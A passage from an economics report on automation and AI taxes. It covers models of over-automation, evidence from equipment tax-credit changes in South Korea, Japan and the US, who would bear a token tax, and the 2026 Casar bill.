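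Beraja and Zorzi fit a version of their model to the US economy since 1980. In this version, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level with the tax and 16 years without it. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The theoretical result, in which nobody loses, therefore does not hold here. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. The earlier working paper (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) put it at 4 percent, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on modeling choices, even if its direction does not.

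Instead of taxing automation, a government could give displaced workers money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per automated worker would help those workers as much as the tax. They prefer the tax because the supplements would cost far more in total than the United States spends on its comparable program for workers who lose jobs to trade. A government willing to spend that much, or to lend to people between jobs on easy terms, would have little need to slow automation.

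This argument also fits AI less well than it fits robots. It holds only for workers with little savings, such as cashiers, drivers and assembly-line workers. Beraja and Zorzi note that language software tends to affect better-paid, skilled workers who can borrow more easily. The argument would cover a call-center agent, but it would cover a laid-off lawyer with a paid-off house only briefly, if at all.

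### Layoffs and lost customers

When an insurer lays off 500 people, they spend less at restaurants, car dealers and other insurers. This lost spending is the basis for a large automation tax in a 2026 model. In the model, firms automate so much that their own profits fall, but no firm would gain by stopping alone.

The setting is one industry with N identical firms. A person does a task for a wage w, and AI does it for c, so a firm saves s = w − c by automating. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore takes this much out of the industry's sales:

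d = λ × (1 − η) × w

The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but loses only d/N in sales. Its competitors lose the rest. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises in proportion to a, the share of tasks already automated. The strength of this friction is k.

A firm acting alone goes on automating until the next task brings it nothing:

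s − d/N − k × a = 0, which gives a = (s − d/N) / k

If all the firms decided together to maximize their joint profit, they would count every lost sale:

s − d − k × a = 0, which gives a = (s − d) / k

The second figure is lower whenever there is more than one firm and displaced workers lose income. A tax on each automated task closes the gap if it equals the lost sales that land on competitors:

tax = d × (1 − 1/N)

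In a numerical example, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30, workers spend half their income in the industry, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, the friction is 1, and there are seven firms. Automating a task saves 0.70 but reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firm that automates bears a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, so each firm automates 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 of its tasks. If the firms decided together, each would automate 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. A tax of 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 per automated task would bring them to that level, doubling the price of the AI.

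Firms and workers both lose from the extra automation. Compared with a world without AI, firms gain 0.061 per task if they all stop at 0.35, but only 0.016 if they all go to 0.65. Workers' average income falls from 1 to 0.755 in the first case and to 0.545 in the second. Yet a single firm that held back to 0.35 while the other six stayed at 0.65 would lose 0.045 per task by doing so. A promise among the firms to hold back would not last, since each would do better by breaking it. With only one firm in the industry, there would be no extra automation, because all the lost customers would be its own.

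The tax makes firms better off only if they get the money back. At 0.35 automation, each firm pays 0.105 per task, which is more than the 0.061 it gains. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments that do not depend on how much a firm automates, each firm keeps the full 0.061. The government could spend the money on displaced workers instead, but then firms would be worse off than with no tax. Half the tax, 0.15, would recover three-quarters of the profit lost to over-automation, so the rate does not have to be exact.

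#### Why a profit tax or a basic income changes nothing here

If the government takes a quarter of every firm's profit, the 0.65 that a firm gains by automating its first task, after its own lost sales, shrinks by a quarter. The friction cost it pays on later tasks shrinks by the same proportion, so the two still balance at 0.65. The amount of automation that maximizes a firm's profit before tax therefore also maximizes it after tax. This holds because the model's profit tax lets firms deduct every cost in full.

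A universal basic income fails for a similar reason. Paying everyone the same amount, employed or not, gives customers more to spend and raises every firm's sales. But a firm gets those extra sales whether or not it automates, so they don't affect its decision. A basic income could even make things slightly worse, because higher profits would draw new firms into the industry, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the damage it does.

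Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs reduce the sales lost with each layoff. If displaced workers recovered 65 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly would shrink from 0.30 to 0.15. Retraining that leads to decent jobs would work in the same way. Requiring firms to share profits with their workers also narrows the gap but does not close it, because workers spend some of that money in other industries.

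#### How much of this survives

The tax of 0.30 depends on who spends money and where. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend some there, the gap narrows but does not close. In the example, if owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms would automate about 0.61 of their tasks, still far above 0.35.

That reply covers only the owners. Firms also pay for the AI and for fitting it into their work, and in the model the people who receive this money spend none of it on the industry's products. But software engineers and data center electricians buy insurance too. If everyone paid by these firms, whether as a worker, an owner or a supplier, spent the same share of that money on the industry's products, total sales would be the same however much the firms automated, leaving aside what displaced workers earn elsewhere.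 Seven firms would then automate 0.70 of their tasks whether they acted separately or cooperated, and the right tax would be zero.

So the argument holds only if wages come back to the industry as sales more reliably than other income does. That may well be true for one industry, since rich households save more of their income. It is much less certain for a whole economy, because savings usually finance investment, which is also spending. The model's authors say that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one place cut sales everywhere. But profits and payments for AI also spread to other industries, and their model does not track that money.

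The model also measures everyone's welfare in money, which leaves out what people gain from lower prices. A task yields the same output whether a person or an AI does it, so when the industry's sales fall, it still produces the same goods, but at a lower price. Part of what the firms lose therefore goes to their customers, including the workers who keep their jobs. This omission matters more when AI is more productive than people. In the model, better AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly, because each firm automates to win customers from the others and their efforts cancel out. But better AI also lowers prices, so people can buy more. The authors concede that their measure misses this gain. They say they have found a distortion in how firms compete, and they don't claim that better AI makes society worse off.

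The size of the tax depends most on how much pay displaced workers are assumed to lose. In the example they permanently lose 70 percent. Most of the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues review put the lasting loss from losing a job at between 5 and 25 percent. With a loss of 15 percent, lost sales fall from 0.35 to 0.075 per task and the tax falls from 0.30 to about 0.06. The tax would then add about a fifth to the price of AI instead of doubling it. Firms would still automate too much, though by much less than in the example. They would automate 69 percent of their tasks, when 62.5 percent would be best for them jointly.

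If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation instead of taxing it. If workers end up earning 20 percent more than before, for example, each layoff adds to the industry's sales, most of the benefit goes to competitors, and the best subsidy is about 0.09 per task. The paper argues that past layoffs have consistently left people with large and lasting losses, and that there is little evidence AI will be different. Because earlier technologies often led to higher wages eventually, it also predicts that the best tax will shrink as people adjust. But the studies of past layoffs follow the people who lost jobs and leave out the pay of others hired by new industries, who are customers too.

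Other objections weaken the model's conclusion less. Falling wages make automation less attractive and narrow the gap, but each firm still bears only its own share of the lost sales. Free entry doesn't close the gap either, because each firm's share shrinks as more firms enter. A tax in one country could push automation abroad, and the proposed remedies are international agreements or a charge at the border.

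There is no sign yet that this is happening on a large scale, and the paper does not claim that it is. The evidence would be mass layoffs together with falling profits in an industry of many small competitors, since ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits, at least at first. The paper suggests watching customer support, software services and bank back offices. Until such evidence appears, the model is a good reason to watch those industries but a weak basis for setting a tax rate.

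### Junior jobs that train people

A job may be worth keeping for the experience workers gain from it, even if a machine does it slightly more cheaply. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study an economy in which people start in junior tasks and move up to more productive work as they gain experience. Automating the junior tasks shifts more of a person's lifetime pay into later years, which makes careers that need long experience less attractive. Fewer people enter them, and eventually there are fewer experienced workers. When the machines are barely worth buying, this loss is larger than the saving, and the economy produces less in the long run. When the machines are much better than the junior workers, output and welfare rise despite the loss.

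Losing those trainee jobs would also weaken human oversight, because the examiners who can judge an AI's settlements probably learned the work on small claims. A tax on barely profitable automation might keep some of the jobs, but it would do little once software handled small claims at a tenth of a trainee's cost. The tax would then have to be very high to save the jobs, and by Asriyan and colleagues' reasoning the economy could be better off without it, even if the industry had to find another way to train its examiners.

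## What happened when governments changed the tax cost of automation

Economists' recommendations for automation taxes come from models, and no country seems to have levied a tax that would test them. The nearest evidence comes from governments that changed a tax break for equipment. If a government cuts the tax credit for buying a $100,000 robot from $5,000 to $3,000, the robot costs the firm $2,000 more, as it would under a 2 percent robot tax. South Korea made a change like this in 2018. Japan and the United States made equipment cheaper instead, which also helps show how a tax would affect firms if they respond about as strongly to a price rise as to a price cut.

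In all three countries, firms bought more equipment when taxes made it cheaper and less when taxes made it more expensive. Employment changed less consistently. It rose in Japan and the United States when machines became cheaper, but it may also have risen slightly in South Korea when robots became more expensive.

### South Korea: a smaller tax credit

South Korea introduced a tax credit for automated equipment in 2002. Firms could subtract the credit directly from their tax bill, on top of the usual write-off. According to Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, the government cut the credit in 2018 from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large firms, but left it at 7 percent for small firms. The reform therefore worked like a robot tax of about 2 percent with an exemption for small firms. ITIF, a think tank critical of robot taxes, reports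 a cut from 7 to 3 percent for large firms, but it seems to have paired the small firms' rate with the new rate for medium-sized firms.

An earlier version of Braun's chapter on the reform appeared as Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. The researchers used counts of newly installed industrial robots from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, to compare each Korean industry with the same industry in Japan from 2014 to 2021. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 28 percent fewer robots a year relative to their Japanese counterparts. Within Korea, the industries with the most affected firms reduced installations the most.

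It is believable that the reform reduced robot installations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated fall in the detailed results of Braun's thesis is 30 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 50 percent. Korean installations also began to fall in 2017, when firms could still claim the old credit and had a reason to install robots before it changed, although Korean and Japanese industries had moved roughly in parallel until the reform. The new government also cut research credits for large firms and changed the corporate tax rate for the most profitable ones at the same time. The researchers therefore left the most profitable firms out of their company-level analysis, but they could not remove them from the robot counts, which cover whole industries.

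Company accounts do not list robots, so the researchers used each firm's total investment in fixed assets instead. They matched affected firms with similar unaffected ones and found that investment at the affected firms fell by about 3 percent of total assets. That is a large fall, since the average firm in the sample invested only 6 percent of its assets in a year. Kang and colleagues (2024) studied the same reform using tax returns and found that just under a quarter of large firms claimed the credit at all. A cut of two percentage points in a credit that most firms did not use can hardly explain the whole fall.

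Holtmann and colleagues write in their abstract that affected firms increased employment, but the average increase was only 2 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers then divided the firms by how easily they could raise money, using size and age as measures because small, young firms usually find it harder to borrow. The table gives the change at affected firms relative to unaffected ones, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

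| | All firms | Larger, older firms | Smaller, younger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, in percent of total assets | −2.8* | +0.3 | −5.5* |
| Number of employees | +2.0% | +4.4%* | +1.9% |
| Staff costs | −0.3% | +1.3% | −0.4% |
| Sales | +1.1% | +5.8%* | +1.3% |
| Operating profit | +6.2% | +18.6%* | +3.3% |

Only the firms with easier access to money shifted toward hiring, which the researchers attribute to the cost of adjusting. A firm that buys fewer robots needs something in their place, such as other machinery, or new workers whom it has to pay and train before they produce much. A firm with savings or good credit can afford this. A firm that struggles to borrow has lost part of the tax saving that helped pay for its equipment and cannot easily replace the cash, so it invests less and hires no extra workers.

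The investment figures support this explanation better than the job figures do. The two groups clearly differ in how much they cut investment, but the gap in employment growth, 4.4 versus 1.9 percent, is well within the margin of error, so the smaller firms may have hired nearly as much as the larger ones. The new jobs were probably not well paid, because staff costs at the larger firms rose much less than the number of employees. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that among firms with sales of 50 to 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell.

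The researchers also conclude from larger firms' higher sales and profits that the old credit had led those firms to buy robots that were not worth their price. If so, the credit encouraged the barely useful automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", and restoring an investment credit of 10 percent for firms of every size, as advised in The Korea Times (2025), would be a mistake. But nobody observed which firms had bought fewer robots. The researchers also could not trace the larger firms' higher profits to the reform's effect on investment, because the reform had barely changed those firms' total investment.

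### Japan: a temporary tax break for large firms

Japan, by contrast, lowered the after-tax price of robots. From January 2014 to March 2017, it offered a tax break on new machinery and software that raised productivity. Smaller firms had a similar break before and after this period, but large firms did not. For most of the period, large firms could deduct the full price of a qualifying machine immediately or take a 5 percent tax credit.

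Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, used these differences in timing and firm size to estimate the tax break's effects. No existing data set recorded which firms bought robots, so they surveyed 13,000 manufacturers with at least 50 employees and asked each to look up its purchases since 2010 in its register of assets. Only 12.9 percent replied. To check whether firms reluctant to reply were different, they sent reminders to a randomly chosen half of those that had not answered. The reminders increased replies, and the firms that received them reported about as many robots as the others.

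Firms bought more robots when they could write them off faster. A full immediate write-off was also associated with about 2 percent more employees and 5 percent more sales, compared with no special write-off. Adachi and colleagues attribute these gains to the robots. Their main estimate is that a firm that spends 10 percent more on robots has 2.7 percent more sales and 1 percent more employees. They interpret the smaller increase in employees as a sign that robots replaced some workers while higher sales increased the need for workers.

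The estimates are too large to take literally. In another version of the same calculation, buying any robots more than doubles a firm's workforce and multiplies its sales by about eight. Yet the typical purchase was one robot for 8.8 million yen, and the typical buyer had about 90 employees. A more likely explanation is that firms also used the tax break to buy other machinery and software, and the calculation attributes the effects of those purchases to the robots. The tax break was also part of a wider government growth program, which may have helped large firms in other ways. The survey didn't require firms to list robots they had scrapped, so it probably misses some earlier purchases.

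### The United States: faster write-offs

The American evidence is the strongest of the three on jobs, though it is mostly about ordinary machinery. In 2001 the United States introduced "bonus depreciation", which lets a firm deduct an extra share of the price of equipment immediately instead of over several years. Firms that would otherwise wait longer for the deduction gain more. American tax rules set the wait largely by industry, so equipment for cutting timber takes five years to write off and equipment for making paper takes seven, even when the machines are similar. The bonus therefore helped some factories more than others for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

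Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential Census records to follow the same plants from 1997 to 2011, long enough for a plant to reorganize its work. They compared the third of plants that gained most from the policy with the rest. On average the policy cut the cost of equipment by about 2.5 percent. The plants that gained most increased investment by 15.8 percent relative to the others. By 2011 they also had 9.5 percent more employees and 11.5 percent more production workers. Output rose, but productivity did not. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent because the plants hired more young and less educated workers, more women, and more Black and Hispanic workers.

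Cheaper machines can affect jobs in two ways. The substitution effect is the change in the mix of machines and people a plant uses to make each product. The scale effect is the increase in everything the plant uses, including people, when lower costs let it sell more. Curtis and colleagues estimate that the scale effect raised the use of all inputs by about 10 percent, which accounts for roughly 90 percent of the increase in production workers. The substitution effect did not reduce production jobs in these factories, and the rest of the increase suggests that the new machines needed people to run them.

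Comparing plants can't show how many jobs the policy created nationally. American manufacturing was shrinking in these years, so part of the 9.5 percent may be jobs that the favored plants kept while others lost them, and part may be jobs that moved from competitors. Curtis and colleagues found similar effects in state-level data that include plants opening and closing, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

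*Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) studies the same policy by comparing counties instead of plants. Employment rose where firms gained most, but average earnings did not. Each job cost about $53,000, roughly a third of the $163,000 that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for American capital tax cuts in general. Employment rose once and then levelled off while the stock of equipment kept growing, so Garrett and colleagues conclude that firms found it easier over time to use machines in place of people. This change might not show up in a study covering only the first few years.

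### Why jobs are harder to predict than investment

The countries' results probably differ partly because their tax breaks covered different equipment. The American write-offs applied to most equipment, so they lowered the cost of making almost anything, and factories grew. South Korea raised the price of a narrower group of machines, and a firm could respond by buying different machines or hiring people. By this reasoning, a general tax on equipment would probably reduce factory jobs, while a tax on robots alone might save a few at firms that can afford to reorganize. The Japanese results don't settle the question, because that tax break covered more than robots.

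Evidence from outside the tax system is just as mixed. *Robots and Employment* (2024), by the same three economists who surveyed Japanese firms, found that falling robot prices from 1978 to 2017 increased both the number of robots and employment. But *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* reports that when an industry installed more robots, job destruction at its firms rose more than job creation, so net employment growth fell. In South Korea, a paper published by the Bank of Korea's research institute found that employment was about 2 percent lower at firms with robots than at firms without, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*.

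Studies that follow only the firms buying robots will tend to make automation look better for workers than it is for the industry. A factory that buys robots and cuts its prices may hire more people while a competitor without robots loses customers and lays people off. Curtis and colleagues cite research in which robots reduced employment across a local area in this way.

A government that taxes automation equipment can therefore be fairly confident that firms will buy less of it, but has much less reason to expect them to hire. This weakens the case for Casar's House bill and for Gates's proposal, which both rest in large part on saving jobs.

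### From factory equipment to AI services

The tax changes in these studies would do little to the price of AI that firms rent, because the fee is a running expense. To raise that price, a government would need a charge on the AI's use, such as a token tax, which none of these studies tested. The Korean credit covered some software, but the fall in investment came from physical equipment. Intangible assets, which include software, did not change significantly.

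Firms also adjust their use of AI differently from their use of robots. A manufacturer can put off buying a robot for a year, so some of the measured fall in purchases may be a delay. The robots it already owns keep working whatever the tax on new ones. A token tax would raise the cost of work that AI already does, starting with the first bill. An insurer could respond within weeks by using AI less or switching to a cheaper model.

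The biggest doubt is about the scale effect, which produced most of the American jobs. A factory with lower costs can sell more, but an insurer that settles claims more cheaply will not receive more of them unless it wins customers from its competitors. Its claims department could therefore shrink where a factory would have grown. Factory machines also needed operators, while a firm often buys an AI system so that nobody has to do the routine part of the work.

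*Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2021) may be a closer comparison for AI. It examines how faster tax write-offs in American states affected computer purchases and the mix of occupations. Computers are still very different, though, from a system that reads a claim and decides it.

The direct evidence on AI and jobs in South Korea differs from the evidence on robots. The Bank of Korea institute's paper found lower employment at firms with robots but higher employment at firms that had adopted AI. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* found that between 2018 and 2023, older kinds of AI were associated with slower growth in permanent full-time jobs, but generative AI, the kind that writes text, was not. These are correlations, and firms that were already growing may have been the first to adopt AI. Figures that stop in 2023 are also a poor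 guide to how firms use today's systems.

None of the studies of tax changes measured human oversight. Their data cover robots, spending on equipment, employees, pay and sales. In the American records, an inspector who can stop a production line and a worker who loads it would both count as production workers. The hiring the studies found gives little reason for optimism about oversight, because the new employees were mostly lower-paid in South Korea and younger and less educated in the United States. Such people can learn to judge a machine's work, but a firm is unlikely to let them overrule it soon after they arrive.

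Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026), in *Integrators*, start from the finding that firms investing in machinery hire more people without changing their mix of skills. They suggest that the people with the most useful skills for the new machines often work for other companies. If AI follows the same pattern, the people best able to spot a wrong decision on an insurance claim may work for the company that supplied the AI and have no power to reverse the insurer's refusal.

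## Who ends up paying

A government can collect a token tax from the AI company or from the insurer that buys from it, and over time this choice should make little difference to which of them is worse off. Ramzanali lists AI companies and business users as payers, while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, names only large AI companies. These are the legal payers. Economists use "incidence" to mean who bears the tax after prices and wages have adjusted.

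Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the government adds a $1 tax. If the AI company owes the tax, it might raise its price to $10.75 and keep $9.75 after tax. If the customer owes it, the company has to cut its price to $9.75 to keep the same business, and the customer again pays $10.75 in all. Who owes the tax doesn't change how the two sides split it. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this principle to work from the 1870s and show that it also holds when sellers have market power.

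### How buyers and sellers split the tax

The side of the market that can adjust least bears most of a tax. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which AI companies increase the tokens they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price they pay rises by 1 percent. In a competitive market, a small tax divides like this:

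buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The formula holds because customers must buy exactly what the companies sell, so both sides cut back by the same percentage. The side that reacts less to prices needs a bigger price change before it cuts back that far. With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear 75 percent of the tax. A 10 percent tax then raises the price they pay by about 7.5 percent, and they buy 7.5 percent less. The AI companies receive 2.5 percent less per token and, because they are three times as responsive to price, also offer 7.5 percent less.

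AI companies bear more of the tax when computing capacity is short. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes the cost of running a trained model to chips, memory and energy, and notes that scarce hardware sets hard limits. A company whose chips are all busy can't offer much more when the price rises, and it has little reason to leave them idle when the price falls a little. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, buyers bear only 20 percent of the tax. The same tax then raises their price by about 2 percent, and the AI companies receive 8 percent less.

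These elasticities are only illustrations, and the buyers' share varies a good deal with them:

| Demand elasticity | Buyers' share when capacity is short (supply elasticity 0.25) | Buyers' share when capacity can grow (supply elasticity 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 75% |
| 2 | 11% | 60% |

The shortage case describes the short run. AI companies that receive 8 percent less per token will plan fewer data centers, and as capacity falls behind demand, the price rises and buyers bear more of the tax. But buyers also adjust more over time, since they can rewrite their software to use fewer tokens. If the demand elasticity rises from 1 to 2 while supply becomes more responsive to price, the buyers' share rises from 20 to 60 percent, instead of to the 75 percent it would reach if the demand elasticity stayed at 1.

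### What is known about the market for AI

Evidence about demand for tokens comes mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI companies. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared different providers' prices for the same model from day to day and found that a 1 percent higher price reduced use by slightly more than 1 percent. A token tax would probably reduce use by less, because it would raise every provider's price at once and customers would gain nothing by switching between taxed providers.

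Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate a demand elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model version by comparing versions with similar abilities but different prices. They acknowledge that this may be too low, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with ordinary profit-seeking, because a company whose customers responded so little to price could raise its price and earn more. *State of AI* (2026) likewise describes overall demand as inelastic, though hobbyists and people doing development work switch readily to cheaper models.

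An insurer would probably respond less than any of these figures suggest. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models, and the data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. If that makes large companies slow to react, they would bear more of the tax, at least until they renegotiate or rebuild their systems.

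The supply side is less certain, and nobody appears to have published an estimate in 2026 of who would bear a token tax. Irwin and colleagues list the effect on customers' prices among the questions economists still need to model. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* collects reactions to the American bills from across the political spectrum, and none includes an estimate. Economists can compare the prices of taxed fuel where local competition is strong and where it is weak, as Stolper does in *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes?*, but they couldn't do the same for AI until a token tax existed.

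Who legally owes the tax might matter in the first weeks, because AI companies rarely change a model's price after launch. Zhang and colleagues found a change in only about 5 percent of the months in which a closed model version was on sale. Until prices change, the customer will bear nearly all of the tax if the government adds it to the bill, and the company will if it owes the tax and its posted price already includes it. This should not last long, because companies frequently release new versions and can price them with the tax in mind. A leading version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period.

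New versions also make AI cheaper. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71 percent a year, almost entirely because better models replace older ones. At that pace, a 10 percent tax that buyers paid in full would offset about four weeks of price declines. Buyers would still pay 10 percent more than without the tax, but few would see their bills for the same work rise for long.

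### Providers with market power

The formula assumes competition, but the leading AI companies may be able to charge well above their costs. In the median week, ten model versions took 88 percent of the revenue that Zhang and colleagues tracked. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone with the hardware can run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence but accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens. Customers evidently pay for something beyond benchmark scores.

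The extreme case is a single company with no competitors. Suppose it spends $2 on every million tokens it processes. It could sell 10 million tokens a day if they were free, and it sells one million fewer for each dollar it charges per million. Its most profitable price is $6 per million, at which it sells 4 million and makes a profit of $16 a day. A tax of $1 per million raises its most profitable price to $6.50. It then sells 3.5 million, pays $3.50 in tax and makes a profit of $12.25, which is $3.75 less than before. Its customers also lose nearly $1.90 a day, from the higher price and from the uses they give up.

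The company and its customers together lose about $5.60, and the government collects $3.50. In a competitive market, sellers and buyers would split a small tax, with hardly any loss beyond the revenue. Weyl and Fabinger explain that a monopolist bears a small tax in full because it was already charging its most profitable price, so raising the price cannot win back the lost profit. Whatever customers pay on top is an extra loss, which arises because the monopolist was already selling too little and every sale the tax prevents was worth much more than it cost.

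How much the price rises depends on how demand falls as the price goes up. In this example, the price rises by half the tax. If demand instead had an elasticity of 2 at every price, a $1 tax would raise the monopolist's price by $2. For markets between monopoly and perfect competition, Weyl and Fabinger find that, for a given price rise, sellers bear more of the tax when competition is weaker.

Who pays a token tax would therefore probably depend on the model. Some open models have more than 20 competing hosts, whose margins are likely to be thin, so the price should rise by nearly the whole tax once hosts can add capacity. For a closed model that customers strongly prefer, the tax would reduce the company's profit, and the price might rise by more or less than the tax.

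### Customers and workers

When an insurer pays more for AI, its customers may pay part of the increase. Gordon and Patel point out that a token tax would spread through the economy wherever firms use AI to produce something else. The effect on any one price may be small. If AI makes up 2 percent of the insurer's costs and the price of AI rises by 7.5 percent, passing on the whole increase would add $1.50 to a $1,000 premium.

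The cost grows if the government taxes AI at several stages. Suppose a software company buys $100 of tokens and sells the insurer a claims service for $300. A 10 percent tax on both sales collects $10 on the tokens and, if the software company passes that on, another $31 on the service. Brookings' *Future tax policy* recommends exempting sales between businesses to avoid this cascade. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brian Albrecht Cited in Cato Institute Article on AI Tax Proposals* summarizes a similar argument by Albrecht, an economist who opposes taxes on computing power. He argues that such taxes raise costs before anyone has made a final product, and that the costs then pyramid.

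Businesses also pass some of their taxes on to workers through lower wages. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch, 2018) followed wages in German towns as the towns changed their local business tax rates. It concluded that workers bore about half of the tax, with larger losses for low-skilled, young and female workers. By contrast, *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax* (Patrick Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) found that after the 2017 American tax cut, earnings rose for the best-paid tenth of workers in the firms that benefited and did not change for the rest.

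Neither result applies directly to AI. A tax on profit reduces what a firm has to share with its whole staff, while a token tax raises the price of one input that helps some employees and replaces others. If the tax leads an employer to buy less AI, a programmer who writes more code with it becomes less valuable to the employer, so some of the tax may come out of her pay. An examiner who reviews the AI's settlements could also lose pay if the insurer sends fewer claims through the AI.

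The tax helps a clerk whom the AI would replace only if it raises the price her employer pays. Suppose the $52,000 machine in the earlier example is now a rented AI service, and the worker still costs $54,000. If buyers bear 75 percent of a 10 percent tax, the service costs $55,900 and the firm keeps the worker. If capacity is short and buyers bear 20 percent, the service costs $53,040 and the firm replaces her. The government collects a similar amount either way. Supporters who want AI companies to pay the tax and also want it to save jobs have conflicting goals, because a tax that the companies absorb has little effect on the employer's choice.

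### Owners of chips and models

The part of the tax that AI companies absorb ultimately falls on others, including their investors, the owners of the data centers they rent and the makers of their chips. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, but a token tax would apply to every sale and could enlarge their losses. Investors would bear the tax through a lower share price, or future customers would bear it through slower investment.

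Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between the normal return on capital, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, and rents, which are anything above that. Someone who owns scarce chips during a shortage earns a rent and would keep running them even if a tax took part of that rent. A tax that cuts into the normal return discourages building more data centers. The two are hard to tell apart because a high return on a successful model may only compensate investors for the models that failed.

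Albrecht goes further and argues that taxes on capital fall on workers rather than owners. That conclusion, like Watson's similar one, would follow if savers cut back without limit. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo (2022) drop this assumption in *Uneven Growth*. In their model, automation increases firms' demand for capital, and households provide it only if the return stays higher. Owners of wealth therefore receive a lasting share of the gains from automation, while wages may stagnate. By the same reasoning, a tax that slowed automation would permanently reduce what owners of wealth receive, but it would also reduce total output.

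A tax that exempts businesses, as Irwin and colleagues propose, falls on owners mainly when they buy things. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 10 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a tax of about 9.1 percent on wages plus a one-time tax at the same rate on existing wealth. A token tax on final use would be a very narrow consumption tax. A retired shareholder would pay it on her own chatbot subscription, but not on the dividends she receives from firms that replaced their clerks.

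### Countries that import their AI

A shortage of chips would do little to protect buyers in a small country from the tax. In the closed economy of the earlier example, AI companies bear 80 percent of the tax because they have nowhere else to sell. If only one small country introduces the tax, AI companies can use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. Suppose AI companies compete in a single world market, and every country has the elasticities of the shortage case. Buyers in a country with 5 percent of world demand would then bear 96 percent of its tax, and buyers in a country with 40 percent would bear 68 percent. Part of the larger country's tax would fall on AI companies, and customers abroad would pay slightly lower prices.

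Irwin and colleagues favor collecting the tax where people use the tokens, partly so that poorer countries without AI companies can share in the revenue. Those countries would receive the money, but in a competitive market it would come almost entirely from their own residents. They might still want the tax, since a tax on AI services may be easier to collect than some alternatives.

The importing country does better from the tax when the foreign company has market power. In the monopoly example, the government collects $3.50 while local customers lose nearly $1.90, so the country gains about $1.60 at the expense of the company's owners. This happens only if the company sets a separate price for the country and keeps selling there. A company with a single worldwide price would hardly change it for a small market, and would more likely add the whole tax to the bill.

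## What the tax would be charged on and how firms could avoid it

An automation tax has to be charged on something the government can count, such as robots bought, tokens sold or people laid off. Supporters of these taxes mostly care about work moving from people to machines, and no firm keeps a record of that. Whatever the government taxes instead, a firm can try to have less of it while automating just as much. The easiest things to audit, such as a data center's electricity use, have little to do with lost jobs. Layoffs are more relevant, but often only the employer knows why it let someone go.

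### The proposals of 2026

Casar's House bill contains the most detailed tax. Its official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that he introduced it on August 6 and the House referred it to two committees. PRIA's bill-tracker summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists no votes and a fourth sponsor who joined later that month.

A company that develops or sells access to large AI models would owe 2 percent of the value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Osmonbekov reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise when it is higher. Calling this a token tax is a little misleading, because a company that sells tokens at their market value would be taxed on its revenue. On $100 million of sales, it would owe $3 million, since the token calculation gives only $2 million. The tax would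 be based on token value only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company earns from them, as when a customer with a $20 subscription uses $100 worth.

Leddy and Osmonbekov describe most of the other federal proposals, which target data centers or AI companies as a whole.

| Sponsor | Tax | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Introduced in August |
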